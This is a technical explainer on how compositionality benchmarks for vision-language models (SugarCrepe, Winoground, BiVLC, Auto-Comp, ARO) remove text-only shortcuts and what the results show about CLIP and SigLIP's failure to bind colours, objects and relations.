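The last stage, adversarial refinement, deletes items until two blind models, the plausibility model Vera and the grammar model, can no longer distinguish true captions from foils. For each item, a program subtracts the foil's score from the true caption's score under each model. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each item is a point in a square, which the program divides into 100 by 100 cells.

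A 4 by 4 grid shows how it works. The table holds 100 invented items, and each entry gives the number in that cell before and after refinement:

| Grammar gap | Plausibility gap −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 9 → 3 | 12 → 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 2 → 2 | 8 → 8 | 20 → 7 | 11 → 2 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 2 → 2 | 7 → 7 | 10 → 8 | 5 → 2 |
| −1 to −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 2 → 1 |

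Each cell has a mirror cell on the opposite side of the centre. The top right cell holds twelve items for which both models strongly prefer the true caption. Its mirror, at the bottom left, holds one item for which both strongly prefer the foil. The program keeps that item and a random one of the twelve, and deletes the other eleven. Doing the same for all eight pairs of cells leaves 54 items.

Before refinement, Vera would have rated the true caption higher than the foil in 73 of the 100 items, and the grammar model in 66. After refinement, each does so in 27 of the 54 items left. Because the two gaps are balanced jointly, a scorer that adds the two ratings with fixed weights also ends up near 50%: if it rates the true caption higher in one cell, it rates the foil higher in the mirror cell. On the real data, Vera scored between 49.2% and 49.6% on the seven foil types, and the grammar model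 scored 50.0% on all of them.

### What the filter leaves behind

Now take a blind scorer that played no part in the filtering, such as one that picks the shorter caption. Let *wₖ* be the share of items in cell *k* and *aₖ* the scorer's accuracy on the items in that cell. Its overall accuracy is

*accuracy = Σₖ wₖ aₖ*

Refinement changes the cells' shares *wₖ*, but it deletes items at random within a cell, so the new scorer's accuracy in each cell, *aₖ*, stays the same on average. If the scorer is right 90% of the time in every cell, it is still right 90% of the time after refinement. A scorer's accuracy falls only to the extent that it does better in the cells that lose the most items. In the example, suppose that half of the foils in every cell add an object and the others have the same length as the true caption. Picking the shorter caption, and guessing when the lengths are equal, then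 gives 75% accuracy both before and after refinement.

Something close to this happened with SugarCrepe. Udandarao and colleagues ran other text-only models on it, two of them from the same family as the grammar filter:

| Text-only model | Added objects | Replaced relations | Average of seven types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar model that served as the filter | 46.2% | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| Same family, trained to spot paraphrases | 88.5% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
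| Same family, trained to spot duplicate questions | 96.6% | 63.1% | 68.5% |
| Flan-T5-XL, a language model from Google | 97.2% | 74.0% | 79.5% |

The largest gains are on added objects, where caption length is the most likely cue. But Flan-T5-XL also scores 74.0% on replaced relations, where the two captions are about equally long, so length cannot be the only remaining cue.

Adding more scorers to the filter doesn't scale well. With three models and 100 intervals each, the grid has a million cells for a few thousand items. Most items would have an empty mirror cell, so the program would delete them. Coarser cells would keep more items but balance them less exactly. Hsieh and colleagues say they dealt with two biases that people can interpret, and that others may remain.

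### A second image for the foil

Another approach keeps the differences between the captions but adds a second image for which the foil is the true caption, so a model can't use those differences alone to choose the right caption.

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used this design a year before SugarCrepe. Each of its 400 items has two photographs, *I₀* and *I₁*, and two captions, *C₀* and *C₁*. The captions contain the same words in a different order, as in "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Some items rearrange parts of words. Four annotators, all experts in language and vision research, wrote the captions while searching the Getty Images collection for matching photographs. An item qualified if the annotator preferred *C₀* with *I₀* and *C₁* with *I₁* over the crossed pairings.

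A model scores all four pairings. Thrush and colleagues then compute three measures for each item, each of which is either 0 or 1:

- The text score is 1 if the model picks the right caption for both images: *s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀)* and *s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁)*.
- The image score is 1 if it picks the right image for both captions: *s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁)* and *s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀)*.
- The group score is 1 if both of the others are.

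Suppose that the dog photograph has a partner showing a white dog and a brown cat, and that a model gives these invented scores:

| | Brown dog, white cat (photo) | White dog, brown cat (photo) |
|---|---|---|
| "a brown dog and a white cat" | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| "a white dog and a brown cat" | 0.29 | 0.36 |

In each column, the correct caption for that photograph scores higher, so the text score is 1. In the top row, the wrong photograph scores higher, because the model gives the second photograph higher scores with either caption. The image score is therefore 0, and so is the group score.

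### Why a blind scorer gets zero

A blind scorer gives a caption the same score whatever the image, so *s(C, I) = b(C)* for some function *b*. To get a text score of 1, it would need

*b(C₀) > b(C₁)* and *b(C₁) > b(C₀)*

A blind scorer gives a caption *C* the same score *b(C)* whatever the image. Its text score is zero on every item, because it would need both *b(C₀) > b(C₁)* and *b(C₁) > b(C₀)*. Its image score is also zero, because it would need *b(C₀) > b(C₀)*. This holds however well the scorer judges plausibility, grammar or length. By the same argument, a scorer that looks only at the image gets zero on all three measures.

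A model that scores at random does better than that. Suppose it draws four independent scores, one for each pairing of a caption with an image. The text score depends on two comparisons that have no scores in common, and the model gets each one right half the time, so chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The same is true of the image score. For the group score, both correct pairings must score higher than both wrong ones. There are six equally likely choices for the top two pairings, and only one consists of the two correct pairings, so chance is 1/6.

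The chance level for a paired test depends on whether the model produces scores or answers. For a generative model that guesses separately on each of the four questions, it is 1/4 times 1/4, or 1/16. This multiplication is wrong for a model that produces scores, because the text and image scores use the same four numbers.

Since noise gives 25% and a fixed preference gives zero, a result below chance is informative. It means that the model tends to favour one caption or one image in both comparisons. That is the usual pattern on Winoground:

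| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Blind scorer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Crowdworkers | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Best 2022 result on each measure | 38.0% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| CLIP, 2022 | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| SigLIP 2 Giant, 2025 | 38.8% | 17.0% | 13.3% |

The last row comes from *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025). The contrastive model in that row is three years newer than the others, but its image and group scores are still below chance. In 2022, models did worst on items whose two photographs came from the same series, with the same people and background. Most models got a group score of zero on these items.

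### Text preferences count against a model

Few models are completely blind, but many rely partly on the caption's plausibility. Suppose that the score is a sum *b(C) + m(C, I)*, where *m* measures the match with the image. Let *β = b(C₀) − b(C₁)* be the model's preference for the first caption, and let *d₀* and *d₁* be the margins by which *m* favours the right caption for each image. The text score is 1 only if

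*−d₀ < β < d₁*

With margins of 0.02 and a preference of 0.05, the model gets the first image right and the second wrong. An ordinary foil test would include only the first image, where the preference helps. The paired test therefore removes the reward for guessing from the text, but it can also hide an ability to match captions to images. A text score of 0 may mean that the model doesn't distinguish between the two images, or that it does but its preference for one caption is stronger.

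### Does Winoground test composition?

Removing text shortcuts does not ensure that an item tests composition. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, went through all 400 items and tagged those that need something else. An item can have more than one tag, and the first, third and last of these counts come from their published item lists:

| What the item involves | Items |
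|---|---|
| The swapped words change meaning altogether, as in the idiom "fishing for compliments" | 30 |
| A key detail is small, blurred or hard to see | 38 |
| A caption fits both images or neither, unless one compares them | 46 |
| An unusual or unrealistic image | 56 |
| Awkward, misspelled or ungrammatical text | 50 |
| Common sense or outside knowledge, such as the French for "hot" and "cold" | 78 |
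| None of these | 171 |

CLIP's group score on the 38 items with a hidden detail was zero, which may be due only to the low resolution at which it processes images. In one ambiguous item, all ten crowdworkers accepted the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs, including the one in which the child looks at someone through the glass. Thrush and colleagues showed each worker one caption and one image at a time, and suspect that people would do better if they saw the whole item.

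Diwan and colleagues also pooled all 800 images and 800 captions into a retrieval test. A model that recognises what a caption is about but cannot tell it from its partner should still rank the pair's two images first and second. CLIP ranked the correct image in its top two for only 54.4% of the captions, so for nearly half of them its difficulty went beyond telling the two arrangements apart.

The 171 untagged items are not much easier. SigLIP 2 Giant has a group score of 15.2% on them, compared with 13.3% on all 400. The tags explain some individual failures, but not why contrastive models score so low overall. Each of the 171 items changes the score by about 0.6 points, so small differences between models mean little.

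Shared wording was not the main obstacle either. Diwan and colleagues rewrote each caption using synonyms, paraphrases and back-translation, so that the two captions no longer had the same words. Averaging in the scores of these variants, or taking the highest, barely changed the results. CLIP's group score went from 9.50% to 9.75%. The researchers suspect that the models fail at combining language with vision rather than at interpreting the caption. Some of the rewritten captions were poor English, though, so the experiment is a weak test of how well models handle clearly different wording.

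Paired photographs also move the plausibility problem from text to images. A caption that describes an odd arrangement needs a matching picture, and such pictures are rare and look strange. This partly explains the 56 unusual images and the benchmark's small size.

### Generating the missing image

Image generators can supply images for existing foils. *BiVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024) used a text-to-image model to generate four images for each SugarCrepe foil. Annotators picked the best image or rejected all four. Other annotators then saw the original caption with both the original and generated images, and removed the item if the generated image fitted the caption at least as well as the original. This left 2,933 of SugarCrepe's 7,512 items.

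Dividing BiVLC's published query counts by four shows that 55% of the replace items remained, compared with 39% of the swap items and 17% of the add items. Add foils suit the design badly because the original caption is still true of the new picture. For example, a photograph of a dog, a cat and a parrot still shows a dog and a cat, so the model can only choose the caption that leaves less out.

BiVLC uses Winoground's three measures, and they change the ranking of the models:

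| | SugarCrepe | BiVLC text | BiVLC image | BiVLC group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 90.4% | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| CLIP | 76.6% | 75.8% | 52.4% | 49.1% |
| Open CapPa, a captioning model | 90.6% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 42.0% |
| Detectors of synthetic content | 74.6–77.7% | 66.7–75.0% | 19.6–26.4% | 19.6–26.4% |

Open CapPa scores 14 points higher than CLIP on SugarCrepe but has a lower group score on BiVLC. Its text score on the add items is 14.7%, below the 25% expected by chance. Miranda and colleagues attribute this to the language bias of its text decoder, as the inequality above would predict. The model keeps choosing the caption that is more probable as text, whichever image it is given.

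The last row of the table shows a gap in the blind-scorer proof. Miranda and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell natural images and captions from synthetic ones. The classifiers recognised the generated image every time, then matched each image to the caption that seemed to have the same origin. The proof does not apply to this method because it uses the image, though not what the image shows. The method only has to work out which of the two captions a person wrote to match both images correctly, so guessing would give it a text score of 50%. It scored up to 75.0%. The image score required it to classify each caption separately, which it did poorly.

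Taking both images in a pair from the same source removes this shortcut. Winoground does this with stock photographs, and *NaturalBench* (2024) does it with natural images for question answering. Each NaturalBench sample has two images and two questions, with answers that alternate. For the dog photograph and its partner, the questions could be "Is the dog brown?" and "Is the cat brown?". The answers are yes and no for one photograph, and no and yes for the other. A model that gives the same answer regardless of the image, or regardless of the question, gets half the answers wrong. ChatGPT writes the questions from the original captions of the two images, so the test needs no foil captions.

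### Captions that are symmetric by construction

If a program picks two objects and two colours at random, it is as likely to write "a red chair and a blue lamp" as "a blue chair and a red lamp". If it then draws a picture for the caption it wrote and uses the other as the foil, nothing in the text indicates which caption is true. A scorer that sees only the text has an expected accuracy of exactly 50%, because whichever caption it scores higher is equally likely to be the true one or the foil.

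*Auto-Comp* (2026) follows this recipe for a vocabulary of 250 objects, 20 colours and four spatial relations (over, under, left of, right of). It works in these steps:

1. A program defines a scene with two or three objects and assigns a colour to each, or links them in a chain of spatial relations.
2. A template writes a plain caption that ends "on a white background". Gemma-3-12B, a generative vision-language model from Google, writes a more natural one that places the same objects in a realistic setting. The program discards the scene if the natural caption does not attach each colour or relation to the right object.
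3. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator, draws a picture for each caption.
4. An object detector checks that every object is present in the right number. For plain captions, another check makes sure that the background is white.
5. Gemma-3-12B looks at the picture and answers questions such as "What color is the monitor?". The picture stays only if every answer matches the scene.
6. A program makes the foils by moving words around in the caption.

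Image generators have trouble with binding too. In one collection, 26,388 plain pictures from 100,000 two-object colour scenes passed the checks, compared with 3,074 from 100,000 three-object colour scenes. The whole collection has 175,221 images with captions.

The swap foils reassign the colours among the objects in every possible way, which gives *N! − 1* foils for *N* objects. In the position scenes, the objects trade places instead. A second kind of test, the "confusion" sets, also allows words to repeat, as in "a red chair and a red lamp" or "a red chair and a blue chair". It fills every object slot with any of the scene's objects and every colour slot with any of its colours:

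| Scene | Swap foils | Confusion foils | Formula for confusion foils | Chance on confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects, colours | 1 | 15 | *Nᴺ · Nᴺ − 1* | 6.3% |
| Three objects, colours | 5 | 728 | *Nᴺ · Nᴺ − 1* | 0.1% |
| Two objects, position | 1 | 3 | *Nᴺ · (N − 1)ᴺ⁻¹ − 1* | 25.0% |
| Three objects, position | 5 | 107 | *Nᴺ · (N − 1)ᴺ⁻¹ − 1* | 0.9% |

The colour formula counts one foil too many in the two-object case. Its 15 foils include "a blue lamp and a red chair", which describes the same scene as the correct caption, "a red chair and a blue lamp". With three objects, five of the 728 foils are true for the same reason. People chose the intended caption in at least 95% of two-object colour confusion items, which would be hard if the options included a second true caption, so the researchers may have removed these cases without adjusting the count.

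### How symmetric is it in practice?

Gemma-3-12B was the blind model that scored 51.2% on the two-object swaps, a near-chance result that fits the argument for symmetry. On three-object swaps it scored 17.4%, where chance was 16.7%. On the confusion sets it scored 6.5% with two objects and 2.1% with three, where a cap of 50 captions put chance at 2.0%.

The confusion sets are not symmetric, however, because the true caption never repeats an object or a colour, while most of the foils do. Only four of the 16 captions for a two-object colour scene have no repeats, so a blind program that picks one of those four at random is right 25% of the time, four times the chance level. Gemma evidently did not use this rule, but a model could learn it by training on such items.

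The swap sets could leak in a subtler way, through the image checks. Let *r* be the share of pictures that survive for one arrangement and *r′* the share for the swapped one. Among the surviving items, a blind scorer that prefers the easier arrangement is right with probability

*r / (r + r′)*

Suppose the generator succeeds with a red fire hydrant beside a blue chair in 40% of attempts and with a blue hydrant beside a red chair in 20%. A model that knows hydrants are usually red could then score 67% on this pair without seeing the image, even though the program proposed both scenes equally often. Actual survival rates did vary by colour and relation. Olive and magenta objects survived less often than other colours, and "over" survived most often of the four relations and "under" least often. The overall leak seems small, given Gemma's 51.2%, but the published figure does not separate colours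 from positions. Keeping a scene only when the pictures for both arrangements survive would restore the balance and supply the second image for Winoground's measures.

In this project, Gemma-3-12B writes the natural captions, checks the colours and positions in the pictures, serves as the blind baseline, and is one of the models under test. Its use as a checker could favour it over the contrastive models, because a picture whose colours it misreads never enters the benchmark. But Gemma did slightly worse than two other generative models on two-object colour swaps, so any advantage there is probably small. If Gemma leaves traces in the natural captions it writes, using it as the blind baseline is also a poor way to show that no other model can find them.

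Human checks support the Gemma-based validation. Four graduate-level evaluators examined a sample of 200 scenes, and their majority verdict agreed with the automatic checks in 94% to 98% of cases. A separate team of four took the finished tests and scored between 93.5% and 97.5%. Most of their errors came from similar colours, such as gold and yellow, and from unclear depth in crowded scenes.

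## Which foils do contrastive models accept?

Contrastive models reject most foils that name something missing from the picture, but they accept many that attach the right words to the wrong things. Benchmarks from 2022 to 2026 all show this difference, though its size varies between them.

### ARO in 2022

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested CLIP, BLIP, X-VLM and Flava on ARO's swaps, where chance is 50%. Only CLIP is purely contrastive, since the other three also have layers that process image and text together. The last column below gives accuracy averaged over items instead of relations, calculated from the published accuracy and item count of each of the 13 spatial relations.

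| Model | Attribute swaps | Relation swaps | Spatial relations | Verbs | Spatial relations, averaged over items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62% | 59% | 56% | 61% | 50% |
| BLIP | 88% | 59% | 66% | 56% | 55% |
| X-VLM | 87% | 73% | 74% | 73% | 58% |
| Flava | 73% | 24% | 34% | 20% | 45% |

CLIP and BLIP have the same score on relation swaps, but neither is good at both spatial relations and verbs. BLIP does better on spatial relations, and CLIP does better on verbs.

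The last column is lower for X-VLM and BLIP because most of its items test "left" or "right", and all four models scored between 49% and 52% on both. X-VLM's scores of 86% on "on" and 82% on "behind" raise its average across relations to 74%, but it did only slightly better than chance on a typical spatial item in ARO.

CLIP also accepted foils that are absurd as text. On the 949 items about wearing, where the foil has the form "the shirt is wearing the man", CLIP chose the true caption 47% of the time and BLIP chose it 48% of the time.

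Flava's results suggest a different kind of error. It scored 78% on "in front of" and 28% on "behind", two relations that describe the same arrangement with the objects swapped. A model would show this pattern if it tended to put the same object first whatever the relation, picking both "the dog is in front of the tree" and "the dog is behind the tree".

To compare models with people, Hsieh and colleagues rebuilt the rule-based foils of CREPE and ARO on COCO captions in 2023, as a choice between two captions:

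| Rule-based foil | People | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 95.3% | 75.7% |
| Swap | 100% | 71.6% |
| Negate | 99.3% | 76.9% |
| Shuffle | 96.0% | 72.1% |

CLIP scored 20 to 28 points below people on every type. These foils contain the text shortcuts described earlier, so the scores could overstate how much CLIP understands from the image. The scores also combine objects, attributes and relations, which differ a great deal.

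### SugarCrepe in 2023

On SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues kept the kinds of atom apart. The table gives OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 next to the highest score that any of their 17 CLIP models reached on each type:

| SugarCrepe foil | Items | People | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Best of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 1,652 | 100% | 90.9% | 96.9% |
| Add an object | 2,062 | 99% | 77.2% | 93.1% |
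| Replace an attribute | 788 | 99% | 80.1% | 88.1% |
| Add an attribute | 692 | 99% | 68.8% | 86.1% |
| Replace a relation | 1,406 | 97% | 69.2% | 74.8% |
| Swap attributes | 666 | 100% | 64.0% | 74.9% |
| Swap objects | 246 | 99% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The last column shows the best score in each row, which may come from a different model each time, so it can overstate how well any single model does. Even so, the best score on replaced relations is 22 points below people's, and the best scores on swaps are 25 and 32 points below. On replaced objects the gap is only three points.

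Larger models did not do better on swaps. OpenAI's smallest model in the comparison (102 million parameters) and its largest (623 million) both scored 61.8% on object swaps. The largest scored slightly lower than the smallest on attribute swaps (66.7% against 68.5%) but clearly higher on added objects (83.3% against 74.5%).

Across the four DataComp models, whose training sets range from 13 million to 13 billion image-caption pairs, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 95.5% on replaced objects but only from 50.8% to 65.0% on object swaps. The largest model also has nearly three times as many parameters as the smallest, so neither gain can be attributed to data alone.

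With only 246 object swaps, a score near 62% has a standard error of about three points, so differences of a few points between models on that row mean little. The gap between the models and people is far too large to be noise.

### One architecture, many averages

Many papers report a single SugarCrepe score, which depends on the weighting. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 averages 73.1% if each of the seven foil types counts equally and 76.6% if each item does. The second average is higher because few items are swaps. This difference is enough to explain why Udandarao and colleagues report a lower figure for CLIP than Miranda and colleagues do.

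A second source of confusion is the name. "ViT-B/32" describes the design of the image encoder, and Hsieh and colleagues tested five models that share it. These averages follow from their results by type:

| ViT-B/32 model | Training pairs | Average over seven types | Average over items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp, small | 13 million | 54.4% | 54.7% |
| DataComp, medium | 128 million | 64.4% | 66.3% |
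| OpenAI | 400 million | 73.1% | 76.6% |
| LAION, multilingual text encoder | 5 billion | 78.0% | 81.9% |
| LAION, RoBERTa text encoder | 2 billion | 78.8% | 82.6% |

A paper that reports 82% for its new method and 73% for "CLIP ViT-B/32" may not have improved on CLIP at all if the two numbers come from different weights or different ways of averaging. The comparison is meaningful only if the paper states both the weights and the averaging method.

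### Auto-Comp in 2026

*Auto-Comp* has the most recent results, for 20 models from the CLIP and SigLIP families. The table gives their range on swap foils, for the plain pictures with a white background and for the realistic scenes:

| Swap test | Chance | Models, plain | Models, realistic | People, plain | People, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, two objects | 50% | 54.9–74.0% | 60.4–76.4% | 97.5% | 94.5% |
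| Colours, three objects | 16.7% | 13.9–19.2% | 14.9–20.1% | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| Positions, two objects | 50% | 53.9–59.1% | 61.5–76.9% | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Positions, three objects | 16.7% | 20.1–24.1% | 27.2–41.0% | 95.5% | 93.5% |

The models recognise single objects and colours well. For a single object on a white background, the largest SigLIP 2 model chose the right caption 91.7% of the time when the foil changed only the colour, and 98.0% when it changed only the object. The same model scored 74.0% when the foil swapped the colours of two objects.

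*Auto-Comp* calls the drop on three objects a collapse of binding. Some of the drop is expected, because a three-object item has five foils and the true caption must outscore them all. A model that ranks the true caption above each foil 74% of the time, independently, would rank it above all five in 0.74⁵ = 22% of items. But the five comparisons share the true caption's score, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and the real figure should be higher. For a guesser, the same multiplication gives 3%, while the true chance level is 16.7%. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored 18.8%, so a third object does seem to remove most of the little binding the score reflected.

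SigLIP models mostly beat CLIP models on colours. On plain two-object swaps, the base-size SigLIP scored 69.5% and the base-size CLIP with the same patch size scored 57.3%. *Auto-Comp* attributes the advantage to the combination of SigLIP's loss function and its training data, WebLI, but the models differ in both, so the comparison can't separate their effects. ViT-H, a large CLIP model trained by the OpenCLIP project, reached 70.6% without that loss function or WebLI.

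The confusion foils, which may repeat an object or a colour, show in more detail what the models accept. With two objects there are 15 such foils, and two of them attach the two colours to the wrong objects. (The swap test counts these two as one because they differ only in which object comes first.) These two account for 45% of the CLIP models' errors and 51% of the SigLIP models'. The four foils of the form "a red chair and a blue chair" together account for 27% and 28%. *Auto-Comp* correctly stresses that about half of the errors are not swaps, but each swapped caption is about three times as likely to fool a model as one of these four.

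Foils that repeat an object hardly affect accuracy on captions about position. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored 57.4% on the two-object swap test and 57.2% with two extra foils that name the same object twice. It almost never accepted foils like "a chair to the left of a chair". In nearly all of its errors, it chose the caption with the objects swapped.

### What a realistic background changes

The ranges in the table suggest that a realistic scene helps with colours as well as positions. That comparison is unsafe, because different scenes survived the automatic checks in the two versions. *Auto-Comp* also has a matched set, restricted to scenes that passed in both versions:

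| Matched scenes | CLIP ViT-H, plain | CLIP ViT-H, realistic | SigLIP 2 Giant, plain | SigLIP 2 Giant, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, two objects, swap | 68.2% | 67.3% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| Colours, two objects, confusion | 46.5% | 42.2% | 52.3% | 41.8% |
| Colours, three objects, swap | 22.0% | 19.6% | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Positions, two objects, swap | 60.8% | 70.2% | 61.4% | 75.2% |
| Positions, three objects, swap | 25.0% | 35.9% | 24.6% | 42.0% |

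On matched scenes, a realistic setting lowers colour scores slightly on swaps and by up to 10.5 points on confusion foils, but it raises position scores by 9 to 17 points.

*Auto-Comp* attributes the loss on colours to visual clutter, which it says hinders binding. But clutter may simply hinder recognition. When the scene became realistic, the largest SigLIP 2 model fell from 91.7% to 85.0% on colours with a single object, where no binding is needed, compared with a drop of three points on two-object swaps.

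The proposed explanation for positions is that a full scene gives cues about geometry. This is plausible, since "under" is easier to judge when there is a floor. But the surviving realistic scenes may also favour plausible arrangements more than the plain scenes do, and the published blind baseline can't rule this out.

### Three places to lose a binding

A contrastive score can fail on a swap for three different reasons, and they call for different repairs. Let *v* and *v′* be the image vectors of the dog photograph and of its partner with the colours exchanged, and let *t* and *t′* be the vectors of the two captions. With all vectors scaled to length one, the model picks the right caption for both pictures only if

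*v · t > v · t′* and *v′ · t′ > v′ · t*

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives a condition that any such model must meet:

*(v − v′) · (t − t′) > 0*

The condition fails if the text encoder gives the two captions the same vector, so that *t − t′* is zero, or if the image encoder gives the two pictures the same vector. It can also fail when both encoders represent the exchange but in unrelated directions, so that the product of the two differences is zero or negative. In that case the information is lost when the vectors are compared. Researchers have found evidence for all three failures.

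### The text encoder

In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) tested the text encoder without images. They trained a language model, T5-large, to reconstruct captions from the encoder's vectors alone, using captions from a set of about three million web images. They then tried it on 18,100 new descriptions, many deliberately odd, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", so that T5 could not guess the sentence by relying on what is typical. They counted a caption as recovered only if every word was right.

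| Type of caption | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| an orange cat | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| a cat yawning | 71.6% | 78.4% |
| a cat chasing a dog | 37.2% | 48.8% |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 23.6% | 32.8% |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 17.8% | 44.8% |
| a cat that is not orange | 10.4% | 32.8% |
| two cats and four dogs | 0% | 0% |

Sentence-BERT, a text-only encoder, produces a single vector of the same length as CLIP ViT-L/14's. A single vector can hold far more than either model stores. When Kamath and colleagues trained an encoder to make captions recoverable from its vectors, T5 rebuilt 92.9% of them, excluding counts and negations. On the same captions, CLIP ViT-L/14 averaged 28.5% and the smaller ViT-B/32 averaged 13.2%.

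Exact match is a strict measure. T5 reconstructed CLIP's encoding of "three shrimps" as "three of shrimp", which counts as a failure although the substance is intact. But many errors were real binding errors that put an adjective on the wrong noun. T5 recovered 34% of captions in which word order matters little ("a cat and a dog") and 15.8% of those in which it matters more, averaged over the four models that Kamath and colleagues built on CLIP.

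To see whether this loss affects matching, Kamath and colleagues assembled 600 pairs of COCO photographs with hand-written captions that differ by one word. They scored them with Winoground's text and image measures, for which chance is 25%:

| What differs between the captions | Captions recovered | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 81.8% | 85% | 65% |
| Verb with one noun | 71.6% | 89% | 84% |
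| Verb with two nouns | 37.2% | 63% | 46% |
| Left or right, one object | 28.5% | 15% | 4% |
| Before or after | 26.8% | 30% | 7% |
| Left or right, two objects | 4.4% | 8% | 4% |

The three types with the lowest recovery are also the three on which CLIP ViT-L/14 scored near or below chance. The link also holds for individual items. The image score was zero for 96% of pairs in which T5 got at least one caption wrong, compared with 59% of pairs in which it got both right.

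Kamath and colleagues conclude that recoverable text is necessary but not sufficient for good matching. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, because a model that fails 59% of the time on captions its text encoder stores correctly must be losing something elsewhere. The claim that it is necessary has weaker support. Captions about left and right are hard to recover, but they may also be hard to match because the image encoder handles position badly, and a correlation across items can't separate the two explanations. One model in the study, a CLIP with a text encoder pre-trained on ordinary text, recovered more captions about time than CLIP ViT-B/32 did but still had a lower text score on them.

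### The image encoder

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* that the images were to blame. They rendered scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours and asked CLIP to choose among five short labels, so chance was 20%. For a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, the correct label might be "red cube", and the wrong ones "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two drawn at random. A model that detects the colours and shapes but not their pairing should narrow the choice to three labels and be right about a third of the time.

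The researchers divided the colour-shape pairs, or in the last test the spatial arrangements, into three groups. They did this so that they could train other models on the first group. CLIP itself had no extra training here:

| Test | Training group | Validation group | Held-out group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 94.2% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Two objects | 27.0% | 7.2% | 31.4% |
| Spatial relation | 26.8% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

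With two objects, CLIP is close to the one-third prediction in two groups and well below it in the remaining group, which contains only two colour-shape pairs. In the held-out group, only 1.5% of CLIP's wrong answers had both the colour and the shape wrong.

The 0.0% for spatial relations is less dramatic than it looks because the held-out group contains only one arrangement, a cylinder in front of a cube. A consistent preference for the wrong wording is enough to fail every item. The captions CLIP wrongly chose all named the right two objects, but half swapped the objects and half reversed the relation.

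Lewis and colleagues then replaced CLIP's text encoder with models that build a phrase's vector from its words by an explicit rule, and trained them to match CLIP's unchanged image vectors. One model adds the word vectors, and another represents each adjective as a matrix that transforms the noun's vector. On two-object scenes, the adding model scored 32.5% on the training pairs, almost exactly what a bag-of-words model should get, and 21.4% on the held-out pairs. The matrix model scored 99.4% on the training pairs but 0.08% on the held-out pairs. Since no text model generalised, Lewis and colleagues inferred that CLIP has major limitations in how it represents the visual world.

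The 99.4% score, however, means the image vectors must have distinguished a red cube with a yellow sphere from a red sphere with a yellow cube. The vectors were fixed, and the training group had 20,000 pictures but only 14 phrases, so the matrix model is unlikely to have memorised the pictures. It failed to generalise from familiar pairs to new ones. Its score of 0.08%, when guessing gives 20%, also suggests that training had taught it to avoid labels it had never seen as correct answers.

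### The match between them

Koishigarina and colleagues argue that information about which colour belongs to which object is lost when CLIP matches the image vector to the caption vector, since simple classifiers can read an object's colour from either vector. They describe the classifiers' test items as unseen compositions, but according to their appendix, the new element was the combination of two objects, and each coloured shape could appear in training beside a different partner. This test is easier than the one by Lewis and colleagues, which explains most of the conflict between the two papers.

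Koishigarina and colleagues tested their linear transformation of the text vectors on the two-object data of Lewis and colleagues. It scored 1.29% when some colour-shape pairs were held out of training, and 94.3% after they reshuffled the groups so that every pair appeared in training. So the vectors contain the information about familiar pairs, and a linear map can make it affect the match between image and caption, but the map does not extend to pairs absent from training.

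One objection to the labels that Lewis and colleagues used is that CLIP's training rewards the caption that best fits the whole picture. For a yellow sphere beside a red cube, "yellow cube" mentions something from both objects, while "yellow sphere" describes only one. The objection is fair, but CLIP also did poorly with complete captions. When Koishigarina and colleagues tested it on three synthetic datasets, it chose the true caption over the swapped one in only 50% to 58% of cases.

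The classifiers show that matching fails because the two encoders record colour differently. Each classifier's weights define a direction in the vector space along which a cube's colour can be read. If the encoders recorded colour the same way, the directions for images and text would have a cosine similarity of 1. On the three datasets the similarity was 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09. In terms of the condition above, *v − v′* and *t − t′* were both clearly different from zero but nearly at right angles. After the linear transformation, the similarity rose to 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65.

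Uselis and colleagues trace the mismatch to CLIP's lack of a simple rule for combining a colour with a shape. They looked for such a rule by training a small neural network to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from only a list of its colours and shapes, then testing it on scenes made entirely of new colour-shape pairs. When training had covered more than 30% of the pairs, the predicted vectors contained the right colours and shapes more than 80% of the time. The vectors predicted for the image encoders contained the right pairings at most 20% of the time.

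The same researchers checked that binding occupies a distinct part of the vector. They estimated the contribution of each colour and shape to a scene's image vector and subtracted it. A classifier then identified the colours and shapes only 5% of the time, down from 94%, but still identified the coloured objects 85% of the time. Subtracting the contribution of the whole objects instead reduced accuracy on coloured objects to 1%. However, a classifier also reached 71% accuracy on coloured objects when the image encoder had random weights, so not everything that a classifier can read from CLIP's vector is something CLIP learned.

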